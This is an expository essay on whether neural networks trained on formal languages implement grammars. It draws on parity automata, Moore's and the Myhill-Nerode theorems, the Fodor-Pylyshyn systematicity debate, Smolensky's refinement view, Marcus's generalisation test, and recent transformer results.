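# Do neural networks that learn a grammar implement it? Equivalence between networks and symbolic rule systems

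## Grammars, networks and the question of sameness

In linguistics and computer science, a grammar is a finite set of explicit rules that generates a set of sentences and, usually, a structure for each. An artificial neural network is a large arithmetical function, and training adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs fit some data. Although the two look nothing alike, researchers regularly train networks on sentences generated by a grammar, and the trained networks then classify, produce or predict those sentences in ways that largely match the grammar's rules. Does such a network contain the grammar or something close to it, or does the grammar only describe the network's behavior?

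The disagreement comes from two starting points, and Steedman calls both reasonable in *Connectionist and Symbolic Representations of Language*. Connectionists start from the belief that mental phenomena come from computation in networks of neurons or neuron-like units, and they expect the nature of these networks to shape what they compute. Symbolists start from language and reasoning, which resemble formal inference, and they expect to describe the computation without mentioning any particular device. Steedman thinks the two approaches are compatible, but their compatibility doesn't settle what a network contains once it has learned a set of sentences.

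### The parity machine

Take all strings of the letters a and b that contain an even number of b's, counting zero as even. So *aaa*, *abba* and *bab* belong to the language and *ab* does not. There are infinitely many such strings, but five rules generate them all:

- E → aE
- E → bO
- O → aO
- O → bE
- E → (nothing)

An arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". We start with E and keep replacing until no capital letter remains. For example, the steps E, aE, abO, abbE, abb produce the string *abb*. Only E can be replaced with nothing, and E is present only when the number of b's so far is even, so every finished string has an even number of b's. The rules also give each string a structure, in which everything after a letter forms a single unit beneath that letter.

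A finite automaton, conversely, checks strings. It has finitely many states, reads a string one symbol at a time, changes state according to a fixed table, and accepts or rejects the string depending on the state it ends in. The parity machine has two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches state at every b, stays in the same state at every a, and accepts if it ends in Even. Research papers usually call this problem PARITY and write 0 for a and 1 for b.

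Parity is a toy problem, but it is awkward for a learner because changing any single letter of any string changes the answer. In most long strings, changing one letter doesn't affect whether more than half the letters are b's. A device that relies on overall resemblance between strings can therefore do well on this majority question, but it will fail at parity.

### Networks, recurrent and otherwise

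A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The outputs of a group of units form a list of numbers, called an internal vector or activations. After training, the weights stay fixed and only these vectors change from one input to the next.

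Training starts from random weights. The procedure measures the loss (how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones), shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats these steps many times. Training a network on parity uses strings and their correct answers, but not the five rules above.

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a single vector at each step. If h is that vector and x is the symbol, each step computes hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), and a second function computes the answer from hₜ. A recurrent network for parity is easy to build by hand. Suppose h is a single number that starts at 0, x is 1 for b and 0 for a, and the new h is ReLU(h − x) + ReLU(x − h). Then h switches between 0 and 1 at each b and otherwise stays the same, just as the parity machine's state does. Training rarely produces a network this simple. The network that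 van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained on parity in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* had 100 units in its recurrent layer, and nothing in its design restricted the vector of 100 numbers to only two values.

A transformer, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025), carries no such running state. It processes all positions of the string in parallel, in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the vector at each position with those at other positions, turns the comparisons into weights, and takes a weighted average of information from those positions. In language models, attention at each position covers that position and all earlier ones, but no later ones. Since an average ignores order, each position also receives numbers that encode its place in the string.

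This design is poorly suited to parity. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer can compute it. Their proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of letters in a string whose change would reverse the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For parity this is n. For anything a single layer can compute, it grows hardly faster than the square root of n, because one layer can only form ratios of sums to which each letter contributes separately. Earlier constructions had shown that two layers are enough, though under assumptions that depart from normal practice, such as position codes that depend on the length of the whole string.

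Results of this kind show which weights exist, but not that training will find them. Van Rossem and Saxe point to experiments from 2022 in which transformers trained on parity generalized to strings somewhat longer than those they had seen, but not to strings of arbitrary length.

### What it means to converge on a grammar

People say that a network has "converged" on a grammar, and the word covers several quite different achievements.

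The weakest is that training has settled, meaning that the loss has stopped falling. This describes the training procedure, and it can be true even if the network has learned no rule at all. Van Rossem and Saxe trained their recurrent network on all parity strings up to length 10, roughly two thousand of them, and extracted an automaton from it at each stage. They treated each vector the network reached as a state, so strings that produced the same vector shared a state, and they recorded which state each symbol led to next. At first the automaton grew into a tree with a separate branch for every training string, which amounts to a lookup table. About when the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, until finitely many remained and the network handled long strings too. This merging did not always happen. When there was too little training data or the initial weights were too large,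 the network still fitted its training strings perfectly but did no better than chance on strings of length 100.

Training can even move a network away from a grammar it already matches. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with recurrent networks whose output probabilities matched a grammar exactly, and optimised them further. For the language of well-matched parentheses, an evolutionary search with a standard penalty on large weights produced a network that fitted the training sample 4.2 per cent better than the true grammar does, but fitted a much fuller test set 10.7 per cent worse. Ordinary gradient training also moved networks away from the exact match. This happens because a network can lower its loss by fitting accidental patterns in a finite sample. Penalising the number of bits needed to describe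 the network largely prevented this.

A network's internal states can keep changing after its outputs have settled. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, kept training recurrent networks that had already learned their target languages perfectly, and found that the extra training continued to compress the networks' internal states.

In a more demanding sense of convergence, the network's behaviour matches the grammar on every string tested. Van Rossem and Saxe's network passed tests on strings up to length 10,000, a thousand times longer than anything in its training, which a table of short strings could not account for. This is good evidence, but it comes from a sample. There are more than 10³⁰ strings of length 100 alone, and they used thirty of them when comparing training conditions. The result also depends on what counts as a match,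 since Abudy and colleagues point out that a network can rank the right next symbol first every time and still have the probabilities wrong.

The strongest sense of equivalence requires matching behaviour on all possible strings, which testing cannot establish even in principle. A machine could work just like the parity machine but also count the symbols it has read and reject every string longer than 10,000. It would need about twenty thousand states, so it would still be a finite automaton. It would pass every test up to length 10,000 but be wrong about infinitely many longer strings. However long the longest test is, a similar machine could pass them all and still be wrong. Edward Moore proved the general result in 1956, and Fields (2012), in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem*, explains that observing a machine from outside can establish only a minimum for the number of states it has.

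A finite test can establish that two automata are equivalent if we already have an upper bound on their number of states, because automata with m and n states that agree on every string shorter than m + n agree on all strings. By Moore's theorem, more testing cannot supply this bound, so it has to come from assumption or from inspecting the machine's internals. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) trained networks small and transparent enough that they could prove them correct for every input, on languages such as the one in which some number of a's precedes the same number of b's. Van Rossem and Saxe's extracted automaton gives similar support. It had far more than two states, but a standard algorithm for merging redundant states reduced it to exactly the parity machine.

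### Same answers, different workings

Even if a network agrees with a grammar on all strings, that agreement concerns only their outputs. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand a device that processes information, and illustrated them with a cash register. The first level is what the register computes and why. It adds, because the order in which a customer presents the goods should not affect the bill. The second is how it represents numbers and what steps it follows to add them, for instance using decimal digits with carrying. The third is what it is made of. The levels constrain each other only loosely. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register using different materials, and a register working in binary gets the same sums using a different representation.

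Convergence in the strongest sense settles Marr's top level and leaves the middle one open. Consider two devices for parity. The flipper is the two-state machine. The counter keeps a running total of the b's and, when the string ends, checks whether the total is even. Here is what each of them holds while reading *abbab*:

| | start | a | b | b | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipper | Even | Even | Odd | Even | Even | Odd |
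| Counter | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The counter and the flipper both reject the string, and they will agree about every other string too. But the counter needs more memory as strings get longer, and it will make mistakes if its display sticks at 999, whereas the flipper keeps no count that could overflow. To test for multiples of three, the counter would need only a different final check, while the flipper would need a third state and a new table.

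The difference between the counter and the flipper is perhaps smaller than it seems. If we relabel every even total "Even" and every odd total "Odd", each step of the counter becomes a step of the flipper. One could fairly call the counter a flipper with surplus detail, much as van Rossem and Saxe's network was a parity machine with surplus states.

That reply is much harder to give for a device that never keeps a running total. Kozachinskiy and colleagues designed a four-layer transformer for parity that mainly works by counting the b's and then looking up whether the count is even or odd. Every position carries a sign, plus for even positions and minus for odd ones. The last position uses averages over the whole string to compute quantities that depend on the total number of b's, and these direct nearly all its attention to the position whose number equals that total. If there are three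 b's, it attends to position 3, whose sign is minus. (This method needs b's to be present but fairly rare, so the full design first splits the string into interleaved strands, adds a b to each, processes the strands in parallel and combines the results.) Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the first half of the string had an even number of b's, so it is hard to see what in it could correspond to the flipper's state halfway through.

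So "the network implements the grammar" has to mean more than that their outputs agree. It means that the network's internal causal workings correspond to the steps of some procedure for applying the rules. In the parity example, something inside the network must correspond to Even and Odd, and changing it must change what follows in the way the parity machine predicts. The theory of causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. The claim must also specify the procedure. Steedman notes that symbolic theories distinguish a grammar from the algorithm that applies its rules, since the same rules can be applied from the top of a structure down or from the bottom up, and with different kinds of memory.

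A second possible answer is that the network approximates the grammar. Steedman takes this view of simple recurrent networks, an early type in which traces of earlier words fade as the network reads new ones. He argues that even when such a network seems to have learned a grammar too powerful for any finite automaton, it has a finite-state approximation that works for strings up to some maximum length. A network's internal workings can also be approximate, if its vectors stay close to a machine's states but never exactly match them.

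The remaining possibility is that the network and the grammar can only be converted into each other. One can write a grammar for the strings the network accepts, or build a network that accepts the strings the grammar generates, but the network does not go through the grammar's steps. Much of the older quarrel between those who wanted to eliminate symbols from theories of the mind and those who thought networks must contain them is about which of these answers holds in general. Possibly none does. The four-layer transformer implements a procedure, counting the b's and looking up the sign of the total, but it seems to share only its answers with the two-state parity machine.

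## Eliminating, implementing or approximating symbols

The debate over symbols took its modern form in 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network to turn English verbs into their past tenses. The network represented each verb as a pattern over triplets of sound features, with adjustable connections from these to a matching set of output features. Its design did not include the rule "add *-ed*" or mark which verbs were regular. Yet its most frequent response to *mate*, a verb missing from its training, was *mated*, as Berent and Marcus recount in *No Integration without Structured Representations* (2019). Linguists had taken children's production of past tenses they have never heard, such as *goed*, as a sign of rules. Rumelhart and McClelland explained such forms without a rule, arguing that similar verbs form their past tenses so consistently that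 the pattern carries over to new ones.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince responded in 1988 by pointing to the network's errors on unusual verbs. For the invented verb *smeej*, the network produced *leefloag*, where an English speaker would say *smeejed*. A rule that adds *-ed* to any verb applies regardless of how the verb sounds, so the network had no such rule. Dupre (2022) uses this case in *Public language, private language, and subsymbolic theories of mind* to argue that networks of this kind follow rules only accidentally. Their outputs fit the rule because of the examples that happen to come up, and nothing guarantees that the next example will fit.

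Rumelhart and McClelland argued that speakers might manage without a rule, so their network did not need to have one. *Leefloag* showed that this network did not match speakers, but it left open whether a better one could. Later networks with more realistic representations of sound did better.

### The range of positions

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, sorted the positions by how they rate two descriptions of the same mind, one in symbols and rules and the other in units and connections:

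| Position | Symbols and rules | Units and connections |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Folklore | Exactly correct |
| Limitivism | Approximately correct | Exactly correct |
| Revisionism | Exactly correct, once revised | Exactly correct for part of the mind |
| Implementationalism | Exactly correct | Exactly correct, but irrelevant to cognitive architecture |

Cognitive architecture here means the basic operations and resources of thought, whatever hardware carries them out.

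With their past-tense network, Rumelhart and McClelland leaned towards eliminativism, the view that theories of cognition can do without symbols. They still held that patterns of activity in a network represent things. Part of the network's appeal was that a single mechanism handled both regular forms like *mated* and irregular ones like *went*. Connectionists were also disappointed with programs built from explicit rules. These programs had proved brittle, and nobody had managed to write down the rules of common sense. Pinker and his colleagues preferred a theory in which people use rules for regular verbs and nouns and association for irregular ones. Association with *mouse* and *mice* would explain why people will accept *bice* as the plural of the invented noun *bouse*.

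Smolensky called his own view limitivism. The case for implementationalism, the view that a network that behaves like a symbol system must contain one, comes mainly from an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn.

### The systematicity dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn define a "classical" system as one with complex representations whose parts are themselves representations. The meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they are arranged, and the system's processes respond to that arrangement.

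Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes P on its tape whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, however complicated P and Q are. The other machine is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". Both machines get the inference right, but the classical machine works because the written expression A&B contains the expression A as a part. The node labelled "A&B" has no meaningful parts, although its label does, and the network would run the same way if someone swapped all the labels.

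Their main argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. A theory of cognitive architecture has to explain this.
3. Only representations with constituents, and processes sensitive to those constituents, can explain it.
4. So a network without them fails as a theory of thought, and a network with them merely implements a classical system.

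Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could implement a classical system. One can build a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, out of network units. *Systematicity redux* challenges connectionism to explain systematicity without implementing a language of thought. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate, and if it does so by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to the classical view.

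Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast learning a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but native speakers are never in this position. This claim is deliberately modest. It doesn't require people to understand infinitely many sentences, which connectionists disputed, and it covers syntax but not vocabulary, since people do learn words one at a time. Some connectionists still rejected it, and *Connectionism and the language of thought* reports that they considered the alleged regularities spurious. *Systematicity* reports psychological data in which people generalise purely on the basis of structure, but Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, cite other work in which people use heuristics that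 depart from symbolic ideals and their knowledge of the world interferes with their judgements of logical validity. Someone who reasons badly about two such related thoughts can still think both, however, so the modest claim seems to survive.

The demand for an explanation is harder to assess, because it is not clear that classical systems meet it. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that if *John* and *the girl* are noun phrases and *loves* is a transitive verb, then a rule that allows noun phrase, verb, noun phrase yields four sentences, including *the girl loves John*. But a grammar could instead have separate categories for subjects and objects, with *John* only ever a subject and *the girl* only ever an object. This grammar has constituents, and its rules are sensitive to them, but it generates only *John loves the girl*. To rule it out, classical theorists have to add the assumption that the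 same noun phrases can fill both positions. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never treat the two positions differently, but this is a fact about which grammars people have, and it doesn't follow from their having a grammar. So constituents make systematicity easy to get but don't guarantee it. If classical theorists may add an assumption about which grammar people end up with, connectionists can ask to add one about which networks people end up with.

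### Constituents inside a vector

Most of the replies disputed the claim that classical constituents are necessary. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered one alternative, in which a thought is a set of features such as {John-subject, loves, Mary-object}. This fails for sentences with two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" gets the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because the features don't show which object goes with which verb. Adding a feature for every such combination would take about as many features as there are sentences.

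Smolensky's answer was the tensor product representation, which multiplies a vector for each element by a vector for its position and adds the results. The position can be as specific as "object of the first clause", so the two thoughts get different vectors without a new basic feature for every sentence. It also seemed to give networks a non-classical kind of constituent.

In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that the network does not actually contain these constituents. Anyone who writes down A&B also writes down A, but when a network's state is a sum of vectors, the network is only in that one state, and the vectors that were added do not occur in it separately. They argued that constituents that do not occur cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why the network treats related thoughts alike.

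Tim van Gelder, also writing in 1990, thought that this assumed too narrow a notion of structure. Mathematicians' method of encoding formulas as numbers illustrates his broader notion. If A, & and B have the codes 1, 2 and 3, the method raises the first three prime numbers to the codes of a formula's symbols, in order, and multiplies the results. A&B becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2250, and B&A becomes 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360. 2250 contains no copy of A, but factoring it recovers the formula A&B. Van Gelder called such schemes functionally compositional because they have general, reliable procedures for building a whole from its parts and recovering the parts, even though the whole contains no copies of them.

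This shows that structure doesn't require literal parts, but I don't think it fully answers Fodor and McLaughlin. A machine can hold the number 2250 without making any use of its factors, even though someone could work them out. One can also write a vector as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, most of which have nothing to do with the sentence. A full answer would have to show that the network's processing depends on the particular sum that matches the sentence.

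If the next step in a network is linear (it only multiplies by weights and adds), its response to a sum of two vectors is exactly the sum of its responses to each. Replacing the contribution of *John* with that of *Bill* therefore changes the output by exactly the difference between the responses to the two contributions. In that sense the contribution of *John* has effects, whether or not it "occurs separately". Real networks also contain non-linear steps, so whether this holds for a given network has to be tested by experiment.

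*On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists networks that people had proposed as meeting the challenge, and observes that it was generally unclear whether they did. One was David Chalmers's 1990 network, which turned vectors for active sentences into vectors for their passive versions without first unpacking them into words. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) concluded that structure can't be the two sides' main disagreement, since many connectionists were themselves trying to build structured representations in networks.

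### Smolensky's third option

The dilemma assumes that a network either has no symbolic structure worth mentioning or implements a classical system. Smolensky denied this, and his objection depends on a strict notion of implementation. In this sense, a fine-grained description of a system implements a coarser one if the coarser one is guaranteed to be complete and exact at its own level. A Lisp program, for example, exactly describes any computer that runs it properly, so one can say what the program will do next without mentioning voltages.

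Smolensky proposed a looser relation, which he called refinement. The coarser description is only approximately true, but the finer description can be used to derive when it will hold and how closely. His model was physics, where Newtonian mechanics is strictly false if quantum theory is true, yet quantum theory explains why it works so well for ordinary objects. Likewise, he argued, symbolic rules become exact only in a limit, for instance as the number of units or the amount of learning grows without bound, or as the overlap between stored vectors shrinks to zero. Real networks stop short of these limits, so symbolic descriptions of them hold only approximately.

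A simpler example comes from Smolensky's exchange with the computer scientist David Touretzky about a thermostat that "bounces", meaning that it doesn't settle at once when the temperature crosses the set point. The rule "on below the set point, off above it" is therefore not quite true of the thermostat. An eliminativist would drop the rule, while an implementationalist would need it to be exact. Smolensky would instead write equations for the bouncing and derive from them how long it obscures the rule and under what conditions, such as rapid swings in temperature, the rule fails altogether.

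Many readers doubted that a middle position was possible. Touretzky took Smolensky for an eliminativist, while another commentator called the view strongly implementational. The philosopher Stephen Stich raised a more serious worry, that if the symbolic theory is strictly false, the things it describes do not exist and science can drop them. Smolensky replied that Newtonian explanations remain indispensable even though their basic entities do not, strictly speaking, exist. That seems right, but only because physicists can say when Newton's laws apply and how large the errors are. Calling a network an approximate grammar means little until someone has worked out when the grammar fits the network and how large the errors are. Nobody had done so in 1988, and Smolensky himself said it was far from clear that networks had the computational power for high-level cognitive tasks.

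### Marcus's test

Pinker and Prince's case against the past-tense network was about one model. Gary Marcus looked for a general test, and began by distinguishing networks that eliminate symbols from networks that implement them. Only the second kind has operations over variables. For example, a rule for doubling a syllable turns any syllable X into XX, even if X contains sounds the learner has never encountered. Marcus calls the set of possible items whose features all appeared in training the training space. A network that has only learned associations between particular features should do well on new items inside this space and fail on items outside it.

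Berent and Marcus illustrate this with a network trained to double *ba* and *ta*. If the network represents sounds by their features, *pa* lies inside the training space because it combines features of *b* and *t*. The syllable *xa*, which begins with the sound at the end of *Bach*, lies outside that space because it has features absent from the training data. A rule treats both syllables the same way.

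Berent and Marcus report that associationist networks consistently failed to generalise outside the training space. In one experiment from 2018, a recurrent network learned to carry out commands such as *jump left*, *jump around left* and *walk right*, but carried out the new command *jump around right* correctly only 2.46 per cent of the time. When the training included *walk around right*, it generalised readily to *jump around right*. Networks with built-in operations over variables do generalise outside the training space, but Berent and Marcus count these as implementations of rules.

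Berent and Marcus argue against the linguist Joe Pater, who had suggested that rules and categories might emerge in a network through training. They say that if this happened, a trained associationist network would be a "notational variant" of a set of rules, meaning the same account written differently. They think that it does not happen, and that generative linguistics and associationism are therefore competing accounts.

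Marcus's test can no longer show that networks without built-in variables are bound to fail. Griffiths and colleagues agree that new architectures alone didn't solve the problem, and that networks trained in the usual way often failed to generalise systematically, even when their training data were perfectly systematic. But they report much better results from meta-learning, in which a network trains on a long series of small tasks, each with its own rules, and so practises generalising from a few examples. Large language models have improved too. Even GPT-2, a small model by later standards, produced new sentences that were mostly grammatical, and about 67 per cent of the sentences it generated had a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shared. However, changes in capitalisation or spelling could still alter a model's behaviour in ways that no rule would predict.

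A network that passes the test might have acquired variables during training, in which case it implements rules, or it might succeed in some other way. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not rule out success, but they argued that it would come from implementing rules.

### Two recent settlements

Griffiths and colleagues use Marr's levels to propose that symbolic systems describe the problem a mind or network solves, while neural networks describe the process that solves it. Modern networks learn from data that symbolic systems generated, including computer code, mathematics and natural language. A grammar helps explain why a network behaves as it does, because training pushed the network to approximate that grammar. The process the network uses could still be quite unlike a grammar.

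The proposal undercuts the inference from rule-like behaviour to rules in the head, which both sides had relied on. It settles little about trained networks, because nobody doubts that a grammar describes the problem when a network is trained on its sentences. The dispute has always been about how the network solves that problem, which Griffiths and colleagues leave open. They say networks might implement symbolic systems, or might differ from them so much that symbols have no place in the theory, but that the truth is likely "somewhere in between".

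Boleda (2025), in *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language*, goes further and argues that language models combine symbolic and distributed processing internally. She argues that language is partly regular and partly messy. English has a sharp distinction between verbs, which take tense, and prepositions, which don't. But *frightened* in *the frightened child* can be a verb form or an adjective, and *a group of students* can take *is* or *are*. Networks suit this mixture because their non-linear functions can act almost like switches for some inputs and vary smoothly for others. She cites experiments in which small parts of language models each handle a particular piece of grammar. In one older translation network, changing a single unit turned the Spanish for "the interested parties" from the feminine *las partes interesadas* into the masculine *los partidos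 interesados*, with the article and adjective changing to match.

Boleda counts a part of a network as "near-symbolic" if it is small and causally involved in encoding or processing a single linguistic construct. She doesn't claim that such parts are the norm. One study she cites found that in a small GPT-2 model, around 90 per cent of the attention heads (the components that move information between positions) respond to several unrelated things. A reviewer objected that nobody has shown near-symbolic parts to work as symbolic components in a larger sense, and she replies with tentative evidence that models reuse some of them across tasks.

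The reviewer's point seems serious to me. Fodor and Pylyshyn's node labelled "A&B" would pass Boleda's test if A&B were a linguistic construct, because it is small, has effects and stands for one thing. But they use it as an example of something that is not a classical symbol, because it has no constituents. A unit for gender shows that the network represents gender compactly. Showing that the network works with phrases would require evidence that it combines such representations and that its later steps depend on how they are combined. Evidence that the network reuses components is a better start on this than evidence that it has single-purpose units.

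### Mere implementation

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that if a trained network implemented a grammar exactly, connectionism would be a theory of the hardware, and the symbolic theory would still explain the psychology. Smolensky agreed about what was at stake, and wrote that such an outcome would be "a genuine defeat" for many connectionists.

The philosophers Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton, commenting on Smolensky, saw nothing "mere" about implementation. Someone enters into a contract by signing their name, and both the signature and the contract are real. In the same way, a brain might manipulate symbols by doing what networks do. They thought it would be a triumph for connectionism to show how symbol manipulation comes about through network activity. Another commentator, Robert Van Gulick, added that the higher-level description is often more useful, especially when the same regularities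 hold across many different underlying mechanisms.

Whether implementation is "mere" depends on how the network came to implement the rules. If an engineer copies the two-state parity machine into a network by hand, finding it there later is not a discovery. But a network that learned the same machine from examples would show that the machinery of rules can emerge from training, which Berent and Marcus doubted.

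The network also matters for explaining errors. Fodor and Pylyshyn note that one can give a Turing machine more tape without changing its program, whereas adding units to a network changes the network's structure. A grammar may allow unlimited nesting of clauses, but a network of fixed size and finite precision will run out of memory at some depth. One has to study the network to find out what that depth is and what kind of mistake the network will make there.

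## Equivalence and conversion between grammars, automata and networks

Berent and Marcus said that if rules emerged in a trained network, the network would be a notational variant of those rules. Whether that could be true depends on how much two accounts must share to count as the same account.

### Same strings, different structures

Here are two grammars for subtraction, where n stands for any number and the vertical bar separates alternative rules:

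- E → E − n | n
- E → n − E | n

Both grammars generate 7 − 4 − 2, along with every other sequence of numbers joined by minus signs. Linguists call grammars that generate the same strings weakly equivalent. But the first grammar can only group 7 − 4 − 2 as (7 − 4) − 2, which equals 1, while the second groups it as 7 − (4 − 2), which equals 5.

Two grammars are strongly equivalent if they generate the same strings with the same structures, or with structures that correspond one to one. The definition allows corresponding structures because some differences are trivial, such as writing "Expression" for E. Taken literally, though, it also allows structures with different values to correspond. Each of the subtraction grammars gives every string exactly one structure, so pairing the two structures of each string is a systematic one-to-one correspondence. This pairs (7 − 4) − 2, which equals 1,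 with 7 − (4 − 2), which equals 5.

Whether a correspondence between the two grammars preserves values depends on how we evaluate their structures, and a different method of evaluation lets us get 1 from the second grammar. We start a running total with the first number and treat each later E as an instruction to update it. If E is a single number, we subtract it and stop. If E has the form n − E, we subtract n and pass the total on to the smaller E. For 7 − 4 − 2, the total starts at 7, drops to 3 and ends at 1. Compiler writers use a version of this method because some simple parsers go into an endless loop on rules like E → E − n.

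### What an equivalence must preserve

The philosopher Kent Johnson, in *Notational Variants and Invariance in Linguistics* (2015), compared equivalent grammars to scales of measurement. If the temperature was 10 °C yesterday and is 20 °C today, the number has doubled in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit, where it went from 50 to 68. Both scales are valid, so "twice as warm" reflects the choice of scale and not the weather. If tomorrow reaches 30 °C, or 86 °F, the two daily rises are equal on either scale. Johnson proposed that, similarly, whatever stays the same across all the grammars that fit the evidence equally well is a real claim about the language, and that the rest is notation.

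Suppose the only evidence is that people accept these subtraction strings and give 7 − 4 − 2 the value 1. The first grammar with ordinary evaluation and the second grammar with a running total both fit this evidence. They differ on whether 7 − 4 is a unit, so on this evidence the bracketing is only a choice of notation. Both compute 3 as an intermediate result, but the evidence doesn't establish that step either, because a third account could add 4 and 2 first and then subtract 6 from 7.

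Johnson's test is only as good as the evidence used to rule accounts out. For speakers, linguists have evidence such as reaction times and judgements about sentences, and Quine used pairs of weakly equivalent grammars to question whether one of them could be the grammar a speaker really has. In a network, researchers can record and change every internal number. Two accounts that are notational variants when judged only by the network's answers may therefore no longer count as variants once researchers examine those numbers.

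### What behaviour requires of a machine's states

If a machine reads from left to right, its behaviour alone determines some of what must happen inside it. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the main result in the late 1950s.

Two prefixes belong to the same group if, whatever string we add to both, either both results are in the language or neither is. By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a finite automaton can recognise a language if and only if the language's prefixes fall into finitely many groups. The smallest such automaton has one state per group and is unique except for the names of its states.

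Suppose an automaton is in the same state after reading u as after reading v. Any continuation then produces the same result for both, so u and v are in the same group. An automaton therefore needs at least one state for each group.

One state per group is also enough. We can build an automaton whose states are the groups. It starts in the group of the empty string, and on reading a letter x it moves from the group of u to the group of ux. Any other member v of u's group gives the same move, because if some continuation w separated ux from vx, then xw would separate u from v. The automaton accepts if the members of the group it ends in belong to the language. In any other automaton with equally few states, each state must correspond to exactly one group, and this determines its whole table.

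In the parity language, *a* and *abb* are in the same group, since adding a string to either gives an even number of b's exactly when the added string has an even number. *a* and *b* are in different groups because *a* is in the language and *b* is not. Every prefix has either an even or an odd number of b's, so there are two groups, and the two-state machine is the smallest. The language in which some number of a's precedes the same number of b's has infinitely many groups, so no finite automaton recognizes it. Adding *bb* to *aa* gives a string in the language, but adding it to *aaa* does not, and the same kind of test puts any two runs of a's with different lengths in different groups.

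The first step of the proof assumes only that the state is everything the machine carries forward, so it also applies to recurrent networks. A recurrent network that computes parity correctly on all strings can never reach the same vector after an even prefix as after an odd one. Its vectors must therefore fall into an Even class and an Odd class, and each letter must take them to the class given by the parity machine's table. This is why relabelling the counter's totals turned it into the flipper, and any exact left-to-right device for parity can be relabelled in the same way.

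The theorem still does not determine where in a vector of 100 numbers the difference between Even and Odd lies, or how easy it would be to read off. It allows any number of redundant states, as in the counter. It also does not determine how the device gets from one state to the next, which could be by table lookup or by arithmetic.

The smallest automaton does not determine a grammar either. The parity machine converts mechanically into the five rules from the start of the report. Each of the four entries in its table becomes a rule, so "in state E, on reading b, go to O" becomes E → bO, and the fifth rule marks E as the accepting state. But the rules E → Ea, E → Ob, O → Oa, O → Eb and E → (nothing) generate the same strings, and in their structures everything before a letter forms a unit, instead of everything after it. The two subtraction grammars also share a smallest automaton, which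 only keeps track of whether a number or a minus sign should come next, so finding it in a network would not show whether 7 − 4 is a unit.

### Why transformers are different

A transformer's attention can use the vectors at all earlier positions, so the transformer can carry forward a collection of vectors that grows with every letter and does not have to compress what it has read into a single vector. Myhill and Nerode's argument still applies to this collection, but trivially, because the vectors near the input record which letter appeared at each position. Any two different prefixes therefore give different collections, even if they allow the same continuations.

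*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes a theory called BAPO, in which the input string can be cut in two at any point. The answer is then computed from the second part, a short summary of the first part, and a few individual letters looked up in the first part. For a language with a finite automaton, the automaton's state at the cut is always a sufficient summary, but a transformer doesn't have to use it.

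The language a parallel device recognises also constrains the device's size. Göller and Manuel (2026), in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, studied circuits of AND and OR gates for regular languages, the languages that finite automata recognise. As strings get longer, the smallest circuit either stays about the same size, grows roughly with the logarithm of the length, or grows in proportion to the length. Parity belongs to the last class, since the languages in the other two classes all have circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size, and parity has none.

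Their argument for the last class resembles Myhill and Nerode's. They construct pairs of strings, with one string in the language and one outside it. For each pair, some gate must be on for the first string and off for the second. Each gate can separate at most one pair that the gates feeding into it have not already separated, so a circuit needs at least as many gates as pairs. This sets a minimum number of gates but doesn't show what any of them represents.

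What transformers can do in place of carrying a state is the subject of *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* by Liu, Ash, Goel and colleagues (2022). The idea is to treat each letter as a function on states. In the parity machine, a means "keep the state" and b means "swap it". Two neighbouring letters combine into a single function, and two neighbouring functions combine in turn:

| Step | *abbababb* |
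|---|---|
| Letters | keep, swap, swap, keep, swap, keep, swap, swap |
| Pairs | swap, swap, swap, keep |
| Fours | keep, swap |
| Whole string | swap |

The string takes the parity machine from Even to Odd. Eight letters took three rounds, and 1,024 letters would take ten. This works for every finite automaton, because the combined result is the same however the effects are grouped. Each intermediate value is the effect of a stretch of the string, and in the example none of them records the machine's state after the third letter.

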